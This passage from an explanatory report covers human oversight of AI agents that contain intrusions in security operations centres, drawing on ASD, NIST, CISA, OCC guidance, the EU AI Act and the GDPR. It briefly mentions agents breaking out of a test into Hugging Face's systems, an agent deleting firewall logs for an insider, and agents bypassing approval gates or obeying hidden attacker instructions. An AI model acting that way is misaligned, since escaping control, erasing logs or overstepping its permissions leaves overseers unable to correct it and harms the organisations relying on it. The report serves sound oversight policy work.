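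The agencies want system designers or operators, never the agent, to decide when an action needs approval. A person should approve high-impact actions in advance, such as system resets and the deletion of critical records. A person should also review requests to delete logs before they are carried out. In one of the guidance's scenarios, an insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it to.

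Organizations should also increase an agent's autonomy in stages and reduce it again after failures. They should be able to return the agent to an earlier version that behaved well. When an agent is uncertain, it should by default stop and pass the case to a person.

For actions with moderate stakes, ASD and its partners suggest approval by several AI agents, with a person added only when the stakes are high. Tests by Tsegai's team suggest that agreement among agents is a poor substitute for a person's approval.

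### Whether containment is a low-risk task

A strict reading of the May guidance would rule out most SOC agents, including some that can't change anything. An agent investigating the strange sign-in to the accountant's account may read her mail, which is sensitive. Containment goes further because it cuts someone off from an account or a computer.

But the agencies also tell organizations to classify each action by its potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. By that test, isolating one ordinary workstation could count as low-risk if the help desk can release it within minutes. Isolating a domain controller or disabling the only administrator's account could not count as low-risk.

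The ASD's later advice is more encouraging about defensive uses (ASD, 2026). The agency published it on July 24, after OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. It describes agents as a potential "force multiplier" for defenders and recommends starting with lower-risk uses before expanding the agents' autonomy and privileges. This implies agents may eventually do riskier work, which the May guidance seems to exclude. High-impact or sensitive actions would still need approval, and staff would need ways to halt the agent and reverse what it did.

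The two positions are compatible if the May rule is temporary. The May document does tie its caution to the current state of security practices, testing and standards. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which sets technology standards for the federal government, also accepts a human on the loop as a form of oversight, alongside defined decision points and approvals. A SOC that preapproves isolating a few workstations, with an analyst watching, could reasonably claim to follow all this advice.

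The May guidance doesn't weigh the harm from waiting, which can exceed the harm from a mistaken containment when an intruder is moving fast.

The agencies' guidance also contains no numerical thresholds, and it doesn't specify how fast an approval or a rollback has to be. One SOC might let its agent isolate computers without approval after 30 correct isolations, while another waits for 3,000. Both would have widened autonomy in stages, but the first record is consistent with an error rate of up to about 10%, and the second with only up to about 0.1%. A SOC has to choose its own thresholds and time limits, and should record its reasons in case an auditor asks.

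### NIST's unfinished profile

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. It is a preliminary draft, published in December 2025 for public comment, and part of it covers the use of AI for defense.

The draft's overview of that subject describes AI as support for human analysts, for example in sorting alerts and suggesting actions during an attack. It also lists automated lockdown as an opportunity and mentions teams experimenting with agents that act against attacks and check each other, but it doesn't specify when a person should approve a lockdown. Megas and colleagues leave it to organizations to keep evaluating whether the tools are mature enough for their needs.

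NIST received more than 1,400 comments, many of them asking for more on agents. Its May 2026 discussion paper is more specific about oversight. It proposes that organizations define in advance which actions need a person's approval and which need only supervision, paying particular attention to irreversible actions. A central set of rules would require extra approval for sensitive operations and limit the size of transactions. Staff would have emergency access so they could intervene, but that access would need strong approval and monitoring.

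These proposals, like the paper's proposals described earlier on failing closed and testing fixes before a restart, are ideas for the next draft, and NIST could still drop them. NIST also prefers to spread the material on agents through the existing profile because it thinks a separate section would be harder to apply consistently. But a SOC manager looking for rules on agents would then have to gather them from many places. NIST planned to release a fuller public draft in 2026, but none seems to have appeared by early December.

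### Newer American advice

US agencies now often write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The term follows an executive order of October 2026 and covers the technologies previously called AI, according to OCC (2026), a framework from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. A document about super intelligence may therefore apply to ordinary AI systems.

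The OCC's framework is for bank examiners, who may use it when they assess how a bank uses AI. It bases the strength of controls on the consequences of a failure rather than on how sophisticated the technology is. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may need closer oversight than an advanced model that only drafts documents. A bank's SOC could apply the same reasoning to an agent that can isolate servers.

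NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents, though the agencies say it may also apply to organizations that deploy them. It calls for organizations to be able to block or terminate an agent quickly, run drills, and have a policy, enforced by software, that sets out responses to defined scenarios. It also calls for them to verify and strengthen the controls around an agent before it resumes work.

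A SOC that adopts these practices needs a definition of an incident that is broader than the agencies' "control incident", because it has to be ready for other failures too. In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that compromise the limits or oversight imposed on it, without instruction from its operator or an attacker. An agent that bypassed its approval gate on its own would qualify, but one that followed an attacker's hidden instructions would not. An agent that isolated 150 computers because it misread a detection rule might not qualify either, if it had permission to isolate them.

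### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, ignore or reverse the system's output, and stop it with a button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. An agent that acts without prior approval while an analyst supervises it could comply, provided the analyst can actually step in. The Act separately requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

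Article 14 imposes only a modest duty on automation bias. An analyst can know about the bias and still approve nearly everything, and the article sets no minimum share of errors she must catch. A SOC that tested its reviewers with planted mistakes would have much better evidence of effective oversight than one that only gave them a training course.

These duties cover only high-risk systems and do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as certain systems in critical infrastructure and employment. The date is August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as machinery.

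Many SOC agents may not be subject to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Act's list of such systems includes "safety components" of critical infrastructure such as water, electricity and important digital services. But according to Recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity shouldn't count as safety components. Recitals aren't binding in themselves, though courts use them to interpret the law. An agent that only investigates alerts and isolates computers at a power company would probably fall outside this category.

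Because the recital uses the word "solely", a company could no longer rely on it if the same agent also monitored water pressure to prevent a burst pipe. The Act's list of high-risk uses also includes AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behavior, so a tool that scores employees to find potential insider threats might qualify even though its purpose is security. A company should therefore check each use of an agent separately.

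### When a lockout is a decision about a person

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already applies and has no general exception for security tools. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Disabling the accountant's account could be such a decision, depending on how long the lockout lasts and how it affects her.

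The law doesn't define a significant effect precisely, so the assessments of these invented cases are estimates:

| What the agent does without approval | Significant effect? |
|---|---|
| Disables an employee's account overnight and restores it before work | Unlikely |
| Isolates a laptop for ten minutes | Unlikely |
| Locks a bank customer out on the day her rent is due | Possible |
| Locks out a contractor for two weeks, during which he can't work or earn | Likely |

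If an analyst approves the lockout, the decision avoids being solely automated only if her involvement is real. European data protection regulators have advised that a token gesture isn't enough and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. An approval log that shows hundreds of requests accepted within seconds would be poor evidence of real involvement.

Article 22 still allows a company to make such decisions automatically if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes them with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Consent is a weak basis for employees, who can't easily refuse their employer. When a company relies on the contract or on consent, the person must at least be able to get a human to intervene, give their side, and contest the decision.

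A SOC can meet much of this without slowing containment. The agent disables the account at 3:14, an analyst reviews the case soon afterward, and the accountant gets a message explaining whom to call. The review keeps a justified emergency measure from becoming a two-week suspension that nobody decided on. But the review comes after the agent has acted, so the company needs either prior approval or one of the exceptions if the first few hours of a suspension could do serious harm.

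### When containment has physical effects

A cybersecurity tool can cause physical harm even if it isn't a "safety component" under EU law. Suppose an AI agent at a water company isolates a computer that operators use to watch the level in a tank. The pump keeps running, but the operators can't see that the tank is about to overflow. Reconnecting the computer takes one command, but that doesn't undo the flooding.

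*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by nine agencies, including CISA, from seven countries, is voluntary guidance on AI in systems that control physical equipment. The agencies recommend limiting AI's active control of such equipment when no human is in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

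The principles focus on industrial AI in general, but several suit a SOC agent. Operators should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control when the AI fails, and should set thresholds for doing so. They also need to keep their manual skills and know how to check the AI against other evidence, such as a second sensor. CISA and its partners prefer designs that send data out of the industrial network to the AI, so the AI has no permanent inbound access. An agent with this design could still warn the SOC about an attack, but a person would carry out the containment.

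Requiring approval is also risky here, because an attacker who reaches the pump controls can do physical damage before anyone approves a response. A plant could preapprove an action that its engineers have tested, such as cutting the link between the office and industrial networks. The test should confirm that the plant can run safely without that link. The engineers who run the equipment should make this decision with the SOC, since the SOC can't tell from security logs which computer the operators depend on.

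### Who answers for an error

The company that runs the agent will often be the first to answer to people the agent harms. Under the GDPR, the company that decides why and how to use personal data is responsible for following the law, even if it bought the agent from someone else. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires the provider to build in the means of oversight and the organization using the system to assign people to oversee it.

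Responsibility is less clear inside the company. ASD and its partners tell organizations to assign accountability for an agent's errors and define legal accountability in their policies, but they don't specify who should hold it. They also warn that when several agents contribute to one decision, scattered logs can make it hard to tell which agent caused a mistake. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work.

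An analyst's responsibility for an action she approved depends on what she could see and how much time she had, even though her name in the log makes her the easiest person to blame. If the request named the wrong server, or she had to judge 200 requests in a shift, most of the responsibility belongs to the managers who designed the process. If the screen clearly showed a protected payment server and she approved its isolation without reading, she shares the responsibility. Holding her accountable for every error would also encourage her to reject sound requests while an intruder spreads.

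A better arrangement is to make the accountable manager named in a scheme like Zeltser's matrix responsible for how much the agent may do alone. The manager needs the power to reduce the agent's autonomy, because without it, naming a manager only decides in advance who will be blamed.

The vendor's responsibility depends heavily on the contract. For industrial systems, CISA and its partners recommend that customers require vendors to explain what AI their products contain and to disclose any sign that it can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The customer should also control when AI features are on. A SOC could add a right to the agent's full logs and to advance notice of any model change. If the vendor replaced the model overnight without notice and the agent isolated the payment server the next morning, a notice clause would give the company a basis for a claim. Without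 that clause, the company might well have to bear the loss.
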